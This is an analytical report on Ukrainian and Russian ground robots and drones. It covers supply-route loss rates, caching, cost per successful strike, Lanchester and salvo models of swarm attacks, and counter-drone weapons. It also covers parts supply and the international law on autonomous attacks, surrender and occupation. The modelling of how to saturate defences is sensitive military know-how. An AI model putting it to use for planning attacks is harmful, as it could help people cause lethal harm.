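| Loss per trip | Trips started per day | Robots lost per month | Cost of lost robots per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 7 | $1,800 |
| 13% | 2.3 | 9 | $2,400 |
| 29% | 2.8 | 25 | $6,500 |
| 67% | 6 | 120 | $32,000 |

When the loss rate rises from 10 to 67 percent, it increases less than sevenfold, but the number of lost robots increases about 18-fold. The army has to send more robots to replace the missing loads, and it loses many of those too. If supplying a position on a quiet road means losing seven robots a month, supplying one on the worst route into a besieged city could mean losing 120.

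Heavy aerial drones become more attractive relative to ground robots as the roads get worse. During fighting for Kupiansk, a Ukrainian drone regiment delivered 9 tonnes in 689 flights, or 13 kilograms per flight, according to ArmyInform's *The kill zone has expanded — the sky has taken over logistics* (2026). Ground robots carrying 200 kilograms could have done this in 45 trips. But CEPA reports that a heavy drone carries about 10 kilograms and wears out after roughly 100 missions, so it can deliver about a tonne in its lifetime if nobody shoots it down. A ground robot that lasts only four trips delivers at most 800 kilograms.

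The 3rd Assault Brigade uses both drones and ground robots, which together bring up to 40 tonnes a week to five battalions, according to Euromaidan Press. Ground robots handled up to 80 percent of its logistics in the summer of 2025. Their share later dropped to about half because of worsening weather and a shortage of machines. Ground robots can work when drones can't fly, but mud evidently limits them.

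### Relays

A battery-powered robot can't go far, so a longer supply line needs relays, with each robot carrying its load over one stage and handing it to the next. If there are ten stages and each loses 10 percent of the loads that enter it, 0.9^10, or 35 percent, of the loads reach the end. To deliver 100 loads, the army has to send 287. If a robot is lost with each lost load, the army loses 187 robots.

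Most of this loss comes from danger along the route, not from dividing the route into stages. A single robot that drove the whole distance under the same attacks would also have a 35 percent chance of arriving. The relay adds losses only at the handovers, where robots stand still while people or machines move the cargo. If each of the nine handovers lost another 2 percent, the share of cargo that arrived would fall to 29 percent.

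Cutting the loss per stage to 5 percent raises the share of supplies delivered from 35 to 60 percent. Ukraine's robots cover only about the last 15 to 20 kilometres, where the danger is greatest, and safer vehicles do the rest. An all-robot army that advanced 1,000 kilometres through hostile territory, as *Drone Wars Endgame* proposed, might need 50 stages of 20 kilometres. Even with a 5 percent loss per stage, only about 8 percent of the supplies would arrive.

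### One depot or many caches

Small hidden caches near the front would reduce the need for long trips at short notice. They would also protect an army from losing all its supplies at once. Suppose the enemy has a 20 percent chance each month of finding and destroying any given store. The army loses a fifth of its stock on average, whether it uses one depot or 25 caches. But it has a one-in-five chance of losing everything if it uses one depot, while with 25 caches it will usually lose about five and has less than a one-in-2,000 chance of losing more than half.

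That calculation assumes the enemy finds each cache separately. A captured map or robot that revealed all 25 locations would make them as vulnerable as one depot. Caches should be easier to hide than a depot because they are smaller, but robots have to visit each one and may leave tracks every time.

Keeping supplies in separate caches also means the army needs more stock. Suppose each of 25 positions keeps an extra 80 kilograms for days of heavy use, or 2,000 kilograms in total. If those days come at random, a shared depot can provide similar protection with about 400 kilograms, because random variation in total use grows only with the square root of the number of positions. This advantage disappears in a general offensive, when every position needs its reserve on the same day. Caches are then much better because the supplies are already at the positions.

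In an interview with the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), a serviceman argued that positions must have an emergency reserve so that soldiers can keep going until supply lines reopen. A robot position would need a reserve too, mainly of batteries and ammunition. Batteries are awkward to store because they slowly lose charge and work badly in the cold.

Supplies that go straight from the depot to a position are loaded once and unloaded once, and stopping at a cache doubles that work. Today this would mean more soldiers handling boxes within range of Russian drones, while an all-robot force would need machines to do the loading and unloading.

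Caches also require more tracking. One depot with ten kinds of supplies has ten stock levels to track, while 25 caches that each hold all ten kinds have 250. Mistakes are likely even when people do the tracking. The LB.ua interviewee said some units reported that everything was fine when it wasn't, which made shortages worse. Weighing the stock with sensors would avoid deliberate false reports, though the sensors could break or lose their link.

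Ukraine, by contrast, has centralised this kind of information. Mission Control's data are available at every level from the battalion to the General Staff, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem* (2026). At present, units could still make deliveries if they lost the system, since they did so before it existed and could plan by radio again. A robot force with hundreds of caches and no people to count the stock would depend much more on its records. It could keep copies on many machines and assign refills by auction, but the copies would soon stop matching wherever the network was down.

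### Replacing the people who service the machines

A supply system without people or central depots would have to drive, load, charge, diagnose and repair its own machines, and find power nearby. Automated driving is the most advanced of these. One US Army project fits large trucks with kits that let a crewed vehicle lead up to seven autonomous ones. The US Army's *Let's Make Innovative Ideas* describes this system as efficient but expensive and still dependent on a crew.

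The US Army's next carrier is the Ground Optionally Autonomous Transport, or GOAT. James Chaney reports for the Modern War Institute that it should carry up to 2,500 pounds (1,130 kilograms), make less noise, support mesh networks and move from remote control towards autonomy. It should also supply more power to drones and radios. Two companies are sharing $22 million to build eight prototypes each, and the Army may then order more than 2,000. In February 2026 officials said they had shortened the test cycle by two and a half years so that soldiers could try the prototypes instead of waiting for a 2028 evaluation.

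GOAT would carry roughly four to six times the typical load of a Ukrainian robot, so it would need fewer trips, but each loss would be more serious. The goals Chaney lists cover driving and local power, but not loading, self-charging or repairs.

Automatic handling is further behind. Bidochko lists routing, loading and unloading among the tasks that the Kyiv School of Economics Institute wants developers to automate soon. Unloading is easier, since an aerial drone can already release a package over a position. To load a robot, a machine has to pick up water, ammunition and batteries of different shapes and secure them for a rough journey. Standard boxes would help, but a person or machine would still have to pack them.

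The most relevant demonstration of automatic refuelling took place at sea. An essay by the investment firm a16z reports that DARPA's NOMARS programme has demonstrated automated refuelling and autonomous harbour operations with an uncrewed ship, the USX-1 Defiant. Commercial docks on land already recharge small drones, but usually on a fixed, level base with a reliable power supply. Connecting a muddy robot with a bent frame at a hidden cache would be much harder.

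Sea Hunter, another uncrewed American ship, gives some idea of how long a machine can run without maintenance. It sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back without a crew, although people from an escort vessel boarded briefly to check its propulsion. The boardings suggest that the Navy did not fully trust remote diagnosis. Sensors on a ground robot can easily detect a hot motor or a weak battery, but they are less likely to show why a track keeps coming off.

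No comparable demonstration exists for battlefield repair. The robot with a hook can drag another one back, but a mechanic then has to fix it. The 93rd Brigade's standard control board is a useful first step because a repair machine could be trained to swap one kind of board more easily than 200. Welding a frame or tracing a broken wire would be harder.

Local power is easier to provide in small amounts. A square metre of solar panel in Ukraine might produce 1 kilowatt-hour on an average summer day and a fifth of that in midwinter. A cache would need 5 square metres of panels in summer and 25 in winter to recharge a robot for one 20-kilometre trip a day. The winter array would be hard to hide from drones, and snow would cover it. For larger amounts of power, a16z, which invests in defence companies, wants the Pentagon to build "base in a box" containers with power, storage and launch equipment.

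The essay also gives reasons for caution. An American MQ-9, a large uncrewed aircraft, needed more than 180 people to keep it running. When the US Navy automated ordinary warships to reduce their crews, the systems did not work as intended, maintenance costs rose and the Navy had to put sailors back on board.

An army could avoid most repairs by treating ground robots like FPV drones and replacing each one when it breaks. It would then need fewer mechanics and spare parts near the front, but it would depend more on the factories that build the replacements.

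## Losses, countermeasures and factories

Treating robots as expendable simplifies repair, but it makes sense only if they are still cheap once losses are counted. A $24,000 robot that does its job is good value, but much less so if the army has to send five to get one through.

### The cost of a success

For a machine that makes only one trip, the cost per successful mission is

unit cost ÷ chance of success

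| Machine | Unit cost | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive ground robot, easy route | $24,000 | 90% | $26,700 |
| Explosive ground robot, even odds | $24,000 | 50% | $48,000 |
| Explosive ground robot, bad conditions | $24,000 | 20% | $120,000 |
| FPV drone | $500 | 10–50% | $1,000–5,000 |
| Shahed long-range drone | $35,000 | Under 10% | Over $350,000 |

The first two success rates are illustrative, and the third is the arrival rate that a Ukrainian officer gave the Lowy Institute for difficult conditions. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces will need 30,000 ground drones in 2026, says military commander* (2025) reports the FPV price from a commander's interview with the Ukrainian outlet Telegraf. The FPV success rate comes from Vernon, who adds that many targets need several hits. The Shahed figures come from CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness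 of Russia’s Drone Strikes*.

The formula overstates the cost of a reusable robot. For supply robots, the army should count only those it loses. At the 13 percent loss rate used earlier for supply trips, a $24,000 robot costs about $3,600 per delivery.

More expensive robots can be better value. An officer told Novyny.LIVE that his battalion adds at least 35,000 hryvnias (about $800) of extra equipment to every robot it sends to the front. That adds 3.4 percent to the price of a $24,000 robot, so the equipment pays for itself if it raises the robot's chance of success from 50 to 52 percent. Armour that raised the price by half would have to raise that chance from 50 to 75 percent.

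The $24,000 figure is also a rough average. The commander who priced FPV drones put a ground robot at about $10,000, while dev.ua's *The Tanchik Droid 12.7 NRC has become available for "e-Bals"* lists an armed Droid at 1.6 million hryvnias (about $38,000). Weapons and electronics can cost far more than the vehicle. The Ukrainian research centre StateWatch prices the chassis of Russia's Kurier robot at about $11,000. A larger Russian robot, the Impuls, costs 25 million roubles (roughly $275,000) when fitted with a grenade launcher, machine gun, anti-aircraft missile and jamming equipment.

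### Is an armoured vehicle worth 77 robots?

According to the Hoover Institution, Ukraine's association of ground-robot manufacturers claims that 77 robots cost as much as one armoured infantry vehicle. At $24,000 each, the robots would cost $1.85 million. The institution doesn't name the vehicle. That price is plausible for some armoured vehicles, but new Western infantry fighting vehicles can cost several times as much and light armoured carriers much less.

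The same money would buy only 49 armed Droids at dev.ua's price. If the 77 robots carried explosives and a fifth of them arrived, they would make about 15 successful attacks. An armoured vehicle might survive many trips, and it can carry soldiers to search a building or hold a trench.

A Ukrainian company that makes both robots and armoured vehicles says that robots complement the vehicles and don't replace them (Mukhina, 2026, *Robots won’t replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both*). The company has an interest in selling both, but Ukraine's 80 percent shortage of armoured vehicles for medical evacuation also suggests that robots have not removed the need for such vehicles.

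### Lanchester's laws

A large number of cheap machines can also be worth more than its price suggests, because many machines can attack one target together. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, described this effect mathematically during the First World War. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers on each side, *a* the rate at which one machine on side A destroys machines on side B, and *b* the reverse. If every machine can see and aim at the enemy, then

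d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives the square law, which states that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant during the fight. If 100 machines fight 50 equally good ones to the end, the larger side has √(100² − 50²), or about 87, left. It loses only about 13 machines to destroy 50 because its advantage grows as the enemy shrinks.

The linear law applies when each side fires blindly into an area. Losses then also depend on how many targets the area contains:

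d*A*/d*t* = −*bAB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aAB*

Now *aA* − *bB* stays constant, and the larger side has 50 machines left instead of 87. The linear law also describes a series of one-on-one duels, in which extra machines can't fight until an earlier duel ends.

The manufacturers' comparison depends heavily on which law applies. Under the linear law, one armoured vehicle would have to destroy targets 77 times as fast as a single robot to fight 77 robots on equal terms, and under the square law, 5,929 times as fast.

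Neither law suits drones that fly only once. Lanchester's machines keep firing until the enemy destroys them, whereas an FPV drone destroys itself in the attack, hit or miss. A formula for salvoes, similar to those that naval analysts use for missiles, fits better:

hits = chance of a hit × (drones launched − drones the defence can stop)

Suppose a defence can stop 60 drones at once, and half of the drones that get through hit their targets. If the attacker launches 100 drones, 20 hit. If it launches 200 together, 70 hit. Two waves of 100 would produce only 40 hits if the defence can reload between them. Doubling the number of drones therefore helps most when they arrive together, so the attacker benefits from coordinating their arrival.

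The square law also fails when defenders are in cover and attackers are in the open. The defenders can aim, but the attackers have to search for targets, which gets harder as fewer defenders remain. If *A* and *D* are the numbers of attackers and defenders, and *a* and *b* are constants for how effective each side's fire is, the attackers' losses follow d*A*/d*t* = −*bD* and the defenders' losses follow d*D*/d*t* = −*aAD*. The attackers win only if *A*² is greater than 2*bD*/*a*.

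Suppose 20 hidden defenders can each destroy one robot every ten hours, and each robot at first destroys defenders a fifth as fast. The attacker needs 64 robots to win. If the defenders were in the open and each robot were as effective as a defender, 21 would be enough. Attackers can reduce the number of robots they need by finding the defenders first, which is why aerial drones are so important to a robot assault.

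### Interceptor drones

Most work on countermeasures aims to make each kill cheaper than the machine it destroys. Missiles do badly on this measure. A Patriot interceptor costs over $3 million and a NASAMS missile slightly over $1 million, according to C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026), while a Shahed drone can cost as little as $35,000.

An interceptor drone chases another drone and rams it or explodes beside it. Ukrainian models cost up to $3,000 on average (Levytska, 2026, *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones intercept more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones*). Even if only one in eight hit, destroying a Shahed would cost up to $24,000, less than the price of the Shahed.

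The evidence that interceptor drones work is good, though the figures measure different things. *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) reports that they made 30 percent of all kills of Russian drones in February 2026, and C4ISRNET reports that they made over 70 percent of Shahed kills around Kyiv that month. A ministry adviser cited by Levytska said they allowed Ukraine to intercept up to 90 percent of Shaheds, but that figure probably describes the whole air defence on its better days. Calculating the interceptors' own success rate would require the number launched.

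Faster drones are harder to intercept. DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026), citing *The Economist*, reported that Russia was testing jet-powered drones that flew at 400 to 500 kilometres an hour, faster than any interceptor at the time. By October, however, Ukraine's combined defences were stopping about three-quarters of Russia's jet drones.

Interceptors are less economical against the FPV drones that destroy ground robots, because a $3,000 interceptor costs six times as much as its target. It is still worth using if the drone has more than a one-in-eight chance of destroying a $24,000 robot, assuming the interceptor never misses.

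Autonomy helps both attackers and defenders. Attacking drones that coordinate can arrive together and outnumber the available interceptors, while automatic guidance lets one defending crew launch more interceptors.

### Guns and nets

A heavy machine-gun cartridge costs only a few dollars, but guns have a short range and engage one target at a time. Ukraine is testing Sky Sentinel, an AI-controlled turret, in combat. The Modern War Institute considers it effective but gives no hit rate. Autonomous drones can weaken a gun defence by attacking from several directions at once, though they are still visible at close range.

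Nets catch a drone's propellers or set off its explosive before it reaches the target. Ukraine has hung them over supply routes. They are cheap and need no power or ammunition, but soldiers have to repair them after storms and shelling. Their effect is hard to measure because a pilot who sees a net may attack somewhere else. Autonomy does little to help a drone get through an intact net, although better software might help it find a gap.

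### Lasers and microwaves

A laser heats one spot on a drone until something fails. Britain's Ministry of Defence puts the cost of a shot from its DragonFire laser at about £10, and in a 2025 trial the weapon shot down drones that could fly at 650 kilometres an hour. The laser itself is expensive, and fog, rain and smoke weaken the beam. Drones flying at 100 kilometres an hour cover a kilometre in 36 seconds. If each target takes three seconds, one laser can destroy 12 drones in that time, so eight from a swarm of 20 would get through.

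High-power microwave weapons and similar radio weapons send out a wide pulse that disrupts or burns out electronics. One pulse can affect many drones, so attacking in a large group offers little protection. The British ministry estimates that each shot from its experimental radio weapon costs 10 pence, and says the weapon defeated more than 100 drones across all its trials. Its range of about a kilometre would leave it exposed at the front, and its pulses could also damage friendly electronics.

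Autonomy mainly defeats jamming and makes killing the pilots less useful, so if armies widely adopt self-guiding drones, defenders will have to rely more on weapons that physically destroy the machine or its circuits. Autonomy doesn't help against a microwave pulse, which damages the onboard computer. Metal shielding helps, but adds weight. The Modern War Institute proposes mounting lasers and microwave weapons on ground robots, but gives no example of an army that has done so in combat.

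### Does this favour attack or defence?

The evidence from 2026 favours the defender in most places. A robot crossing open ground is protected by fewer countermeasures than a city or a supply route, and the drones used against it are very cheap. A $24,000 robot costs as much as 48 FPV drones at $500 each. According to Axe, Russia used mainly FPV drones to stop the attack by 28 robots in late October. If it used ten per robot, it spent about $140,000 to destroy machines worth $672,000.

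Defenders have also done well against long-range drones. Ukraine was intercepting about 80 percent of one-way attack drones in December 2025, according to James Chaney in an article for the Modern War Institute. He argues that this helps a smaller army defend itself but doesn't help it seize terrain. The remaining 20 percent can still do great damage. Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones in 2025, according to Just Security, so at that interception rate nearly 11,000 would get through in a year.

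Operation Vivaldi is the main evidence to the contrary, and Ryan argues that it showed offensive manoeuvre was possible in eastern Ukraine. But the Third Corps had first spent months wearing down the defenders' drones and supplies. Cheap robots lower the cost of an attack, though the attacker's drones still have to beat the defender's.

### How many machines can each side build?

The Hoover Institution puts Ukrainian output at 10 million drones a year and expects it to double soon. Ukraine reportedly uses 9,000 a day, or about 3.3 million a year. The rest may be stockpiled, used in training or rejected, or the higher figure may describe what factories could produce.

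Just Security estimates that Ukraine makes six to nine times as many drones as Russia per working-age person. If Russia has four times as many working-age people, Ukraine makes about 1.5 to 2.3 times as many drones in total. But these ratios overstate Ukraine's advantage if more of its drones are small FPVs and more of Russia's are larger Shaheds.

Ukraine's lead in ground robots is clearer. Its manufacturers delivered 2,000 in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, according to the Modern War Institute. Russia's defence minister said its army received "several hundred" in 2024 and planned to get about ten times as many in 2025. StateWatch's April 2026 report still put Russian production at hundreds a year. Ukraine counted more than 4,000 Russian robots destroyed or disabled by late November, so that estimate now looks too low, even if some robots were hit twice.

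In April 2026 President Zelensky ordered 50,000 ground robots for the Ukrainian army, which would cost about $1.2 billion at $24,000 each. The Defence Ministry planned to sign contracts for half of them by the end of June, according to Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026). Early progress was slow, with units ordering just over 3,000 through the ministry's online marketplace and receiving about 1,000 by mid-May, according to Euromaidan Press. These figures leave out direct purchases.

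Ukraine had contracted more than 22,000 ground robots by about the middle of the year, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026* (2026). In August the ministry announced a tender for another 12,500, Novyny.LIVE reports. The total of about 34,500 is still well short of 50,000, and it counts robots contracted or put out to tender rather than delivered.

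Most of the order may only replace losses. If Ukraine loses a robot on one trip in ten, it lost about 3,100 in October's 31,398 missions and would lose more than 37,000 a year at that pace. To expand its robot force much, Ukraine would have to build more robots or lose fewer.

### Chinese parts

*The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal* (Kullab, 2026) reports that Ukrainian manufacturers still get most of their magnets, motors, chips, thermal sensors and battery cells from China. Nearly 90 percent of Ukraine's imported drone parts came directly from China at the start of 2024, but only 28 percent did in the first eight months of 2026. The share made in China may have fallen much less, because many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely made there.

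Three years ago, the drone maker Vyriy bought nearly 90 percent of its components from China. It now says it gets 70 to 80 percent from Ukraine. But components made in Ukraine can still contain Chinese materials. Ukrainian firms wind motors with imported magnets and copper, and assemble batteries from imported cells.

An executive at TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, told Kullab that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by up to 60 percent and cut production by a similar amount. With the full 60 percent change, a $500 FPV drone would cost $800. If Ukraine really makes 10 million drones a year, it would still make 4 million, slightly more than it now uses. But a shortage of one part could stop production of the drones that need it. Ukraine needs an estimated 4 million thermal sensors a year, for example, and Europe makes about 600,000.

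The European Union has in effect accepted this dependence for now. In April 2026 the European Commission agreed to fund drones even if parts from outside its approved countries made up more than 35 percent of their value, because Ukrainian and European firms couldn't supply enough in time, according to CNA's *China’s grip on drone components complicates Europe’s defence self-reliance*.

Russia depends on China even more, though it has less reason to fear a Chinese embargo. StateWatch found Russian robot makers importing Chinese motors, lithium batteries and gearboxes, some under misleading customs labels. Russia still needs Western chips too. Shumlianskyi reports in *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* that American firms made more than 70 percent of the foreign components investigators identified in two new Russian attack drones. Some parts dated from late 2025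 and early 2026, so sanctions evidently had not stopped the supply.

### What small workshops can make

Ukraine has spread out the last stages of production, so a missile strike on one factory can't stop all output. Nearly 300 companies make 550 types of ground robot, according to UNIAN. *For first time, Ukraine is tendering ground robots to ministry-set specifications* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the Defence Ministry's new tender limits any one maker to half of the robots in each class. Russia's defence minister says that each of its army groups also makes its own ground robots.

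Front-line workshops often finish the robots that factories deliver. A platoon commander quoted in Militarnyi's *Ministry of Defence of Ukraine Contracts Ground Drones Worth UAH 6 Billion* called 60 percent of the robots on the market "a raw product". Ukrainian brigades have workshops of 10 to 12 people who make replacement parts and change radios and software, according to the Modern War Institute. The institute also describes a Lithuanian repair vehicle that costs about $36,000, carries two technicians, a 3D printer and welding equipment, and can work for two days without support.

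| Step | Where it can happen | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Final assembly, wiring and software | Front-line workshop | Finished components |
| Frames, brackets and simple spare parts | Small workshop | Metal, plastic and power |
| Battery packs, motors and thermal cameras | Small or medium factory | Cells, magnets, sensors and lenses |
| Battery cells, magnets, chips and thermal sensors | Specialised plants | Refined materials and costly equipment |

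Production of the items in the last row is hard to disperse. Chipmakers work in extremely clean rooms and print circuits far too small for workshop tools, and a new plant can cost billions of dollars. Battery makers have to coat long sheets of foil evenly and keep moisture out, because a small defect can ruin a cell or start a fire. A small plant can do this, but its cells will usually cost more and vary more in quality. Magnet makers need refined rare-earth metals, and China dominates refining.

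Having many assemblers doesn't help much if they all use the same supplier. If 300 companies buy a chip from one plant and that plant closes, all 300 eventually have to stop production. They can redesign their robots around another chip, but they need time to test it and change the software.

Stockpiles can provide that time, and some parts are easy to store. If each robot needs 100 grams of chips, the chips for 50,000 robots weigh 5 tonnes. One 31-kilogram battery for each robot would bring the battery stockpile to 1,550 tonnes, and cells lose capacity as they age. *Drone Wars Endgame* proposed stockpiling whole drones for years, but they could become obsolete in storage.

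A robot force can operate without central production for a limited time. With 20,000 robots, losses of 3,100 a month and no replacements, it would run out in about six and a half months. It could last longer if workshops built robots from wrecks and commanders sent fewer out. The supply of chips and cells is central by the definition used for the other dependencies, because losing it would eventually stop the whole force. But a parts embargo takes months to empty the positions, whereas a satellite operator can cut links along an entire front within minutes.

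## The law on machines that attack, capture and occupy

An army that could replace its robots as fast as it lost them would still have to use them lawfully. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to new weapons as well as old ones. Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC’s GC IV 2025 Commentary* notes that the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, confirmed this in an opinion on nuclear weapons. The law places duties on people and states, not on robots, so for every rule a person must be able to make the required judgement in time.

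### Judgements before an attack

Three rules govern most attacks. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects, not civilians or their property. For this rule, the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2022), cites Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that binds both Russia and Ukraine. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions requires steps such as verifying the target, choosing the less harmful weapon where possible, and calling off the attack if the facts change.

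Article 57 of the protocol places the main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The commander and operator of a remotely operated robot can keep checking the target until they fire, but if the robot is autonomous, they have to make their judgements before launch, for every target the software might select.

Software can help with distinction in easy cases, such as a tank in an empty field. Proportionality is harder to automate because a target's value depends on the battle. A truck matters more on the day it carries the only bridge for a river crossing. Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (Articles of War, 2026) that AI applies preset measures where a person would weigh the context. A commander could set a cautious limit, such as no attack with any civilian within 100 metres, but the software would count only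 the civilians it detected.

Precautions are hardest to take when a drone has no link to its operator. An attacker must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, but with a V2U drone that has no modem, nobody is watching who could notice this. The commander can compensate only by limiting where and for how long the drone may search.

Autonomy is not unlawful in itself. Mako points out that mines have long exploded without a human decision. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, which civilians can set off as easily as soldiers, while anti-vehicle mines remain legal, subject to the ordinary laws of war. For countries that have joined the convention, the ban would also cover a smart mine that explodes when it detects a person, however good its recognition software.

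Requiring a person to approve each target does not guarantee a lawful attack. Mako reported that Israeli operators in Gaza approved AI-generated targets in an average of 20 seconds, which is rarely enough time to verify who is in a building.

### The rule on surrender

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. They include anyone in the enemy's power, anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and anyone too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* explains that Article 40 forbids commanders to order that there be no survivors. The article also forbids fighting on that basis.

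A valid surrender has three conditions. Soldiers must clearly show that they want to stop fighting, usually by dropping their weapons and raising their hands. The enemy must be able to notice and accept the offer in the circumstances. The soldiers must then submit to their captors. The person surrendering is responsible for being clear, so an attacker doesn't have to guess. But under US military guidance, an army may not refuse a surrender because guarding or caring for prisoners would be inconvenient.

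Lawyers disagree about whether the second condition can be met when someone tries to surrender to an aircraft. The strict view is that it can't, because the crew can't take anyone into custody. Apache helicopter pilots in Iraq relied on legal advice to this effect when they killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender. The more common view is that it depends on the circumstances.

William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, two US Army officers who teach law, take the second view in *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023). They examine Ukraine's "I Want to Live" programme. A Russian soldier arranges a meeting place through a hotline and raises both hands when a drone appears. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge the surrender, and the soldier follows it to Ukrainian troops.

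Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte compare the operator to a lone infantry soldier sent to escort prisoners. They think the Russian has surrendered once he follows the drone, even if it is unarmed, because soldiers can also surrender to an unarmed medic. On the strict view, he remains a lawful target until he reaches Ukrainian troops, but Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte doubt that Ukraine would attack someone following its instructions.

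If soldiers become prisoners of war earlier, their captors must also start protecting, feeding, clothing and treating them earlier. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte ask whether the army has to send medics through the kill zone to reach a prisoner who can't walk, and how the drone crew can tell every other friendly unit not to shoot. They don't claim that a drone alone could solve these problems.

The case-by-case view fits remotely operated machines better. In the summer of 2025, pilots accepted a surrender and guided the prisoners away, so custody is evidently possible when soldiers are waiting to receive them. The strict view would also have the absurd result that nobody could ever surrender to an all-robot army.

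### Machines that cannot recognise a surrender

Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte's argument relies on an operator who sees the raised hands, answers and leads the way. If an autonomous robot enters a trench without a link to an operator and its software doesn't recognise the gesture, one could argue that no valid surrender has taken place, because the robot's side had no way to notice the attempt. Artillery shells are lawful even though they can't recognise a surrender either.

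This argument is reasonable for a drone in the last seconds of an attack on a tank. It is much weaker for a robot that replaces infantry, since soldiers often surrender when the enemy reaches their position. Accepting it would also give armies a reason to buy worse sensors. If none of the machines an army sends into the trenches can accept surrender, the army comes close to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The argument is weaker still for wounded soldiers, because the law protects people who can no longer defend themselves whether or not they signal surrender.

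Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025) lists attacks on people who have clearly expressed an intention to surrender among the typical violations involving such systems. Remote operation could make these attacks less common. An infantry soldier who waits to see whether an enemy is reaching for a white cloth or a grenade may die, while a robot's operator risks only the robot. But this benefit requires a working link and an operator willing to lose the machine.

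### What counts as occupation

Under Article 42 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, an occupation exists once territory is "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army". It extends only to places where the army has established that authority and can exercise it. Lawyers call this effective control. RULAC's *Military occupation*, an entry in an online guide to armed conflicts, divides it into three elements: foreign forces are present without the local government's consent, their presence prevents that government from exercising its authority, and they impose their own.

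Occupied territory also has to be foreign. The ICRC's *International humanitarian law and policy on Occupation* defines occupation as control over territory to which a state has no sovereign title. Ukraine was regaining its own land in Operation Vivaldi, so it would not have become an occupier even if robots had carried out the whole operation. The question of occupation would arise if a robot army invaded another country.

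The leading case on how much authority an occupier needs is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). The court held that Uganda occupied only those parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo where its troops had "substituted their own authority" for the Congolese government's, and that stationing troops in an area was not enough. It found that Uganda occupied Ituri, because Uganda's commander had created a new province there and appointed its governor. Uganda also admitted to "administrative control" of Kisangani Airport, but the court found no evidence that this amounted to occupation.

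Under this test, a robot that guarded a foreign crossroads for 45 days would not occupy it, because, like the troops at the airport, it would hold a place without governing anyone.

Many lawyers think the test is too strict. Experts brought together by the ICRC in 2008 and 2009 to discuss occupation unanimously rejected the test. Most thought it should be enough for an army to be *able* to exercise authority, because an invader could otherwise avoid an occupier's duties by refusing to govern. They argued that under the court's test, Denmark would not have been occupied in the Second World War, because Germany at first left the Danish government in charge.

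### Do the occupiers need boots?

Almost all the experts agreed that an occupation can't begin without foreign forces on the ground, and that air or naval power alone isn't enough. The troops can hold only strategic places, provided they can quickly reach the rest of the territory from there. One expert thought an occupier could maintain control remotely once it had established it. Another regarded troops as only one factor and emphasised whether the invader had stopped the local government from functioning.

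At a conference in Brussels in 1874, a German delegate proposed that a state could occupy territory without forces on the ground, and most of the other delegates rejected the idea. Ferraro (2012), in *Determining the beginning and end of an occupation under international humanitarian law*, gives a good reason for rejecting it. If the ability to send forces across a border were enough, any state strong enough to invade its neighbour would already count as occupying it.

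The ICJ has since loosened the requirement for occupations that have already begun. In a 2024 opinion on the Palestinian territories, it said an occupier may still have some of its duties after withdrawing its troops if it continues to exercise elements of authority. Israel had withdrawn from Gaza in 2005 but still controlled its borders and the movement of people and goods. The court confirmed in 2025 that Israel's duties had remained in proportion to its control.

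Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, concludes in Articles of War's *Of Evolving Belligerent Occupation Law* (2026) that there are now two kinds of occupation. The classical kind requires a physical presence and brings all the duties of an occupier. The newer kind requires only control over a particular activity, such as a border crossing, and brings only the duties connected with that activity. Kolb applies the newer kind to invasions as well as withdrawals, which goes further than the court's 2024 passage about a state that had "previously established its authority". Völkerrechtsblog's *Filling in the Blanks* notes that the court did not say in detail which duties remain or how to scale them.

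### Could robots be the army of occupation?

These sources discuss soldiers, aircraft and border controls, not ground robots, so how the law would treat robots has to be inferred. Robots have the advantage over aircraft that they can stay on the ground. If they guarded the bridges and main roads of a foreign town, kept its government out, and had human troops an hour away, a court could plausibly find effective control. According to Pearce's *A Binary in Crisis*, the Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal's guidelines include whether an army can send troops within a reasonable time.

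The case is much weaker without those troops. Some of the ICRC's experts linked presence to an occupier's ability to carry out its duties, and robots might keep a government out without putting anything in its place. Several experts said this would create a power vacuum, not an occupation. A robot army could then have fewer duties towards civilians because it was worse at governing them. Kolb's newer kind of occupation would restore some of those duties. For example, if the robots controlled the only road into a town, the army could be responsible for letting food and medicine through.

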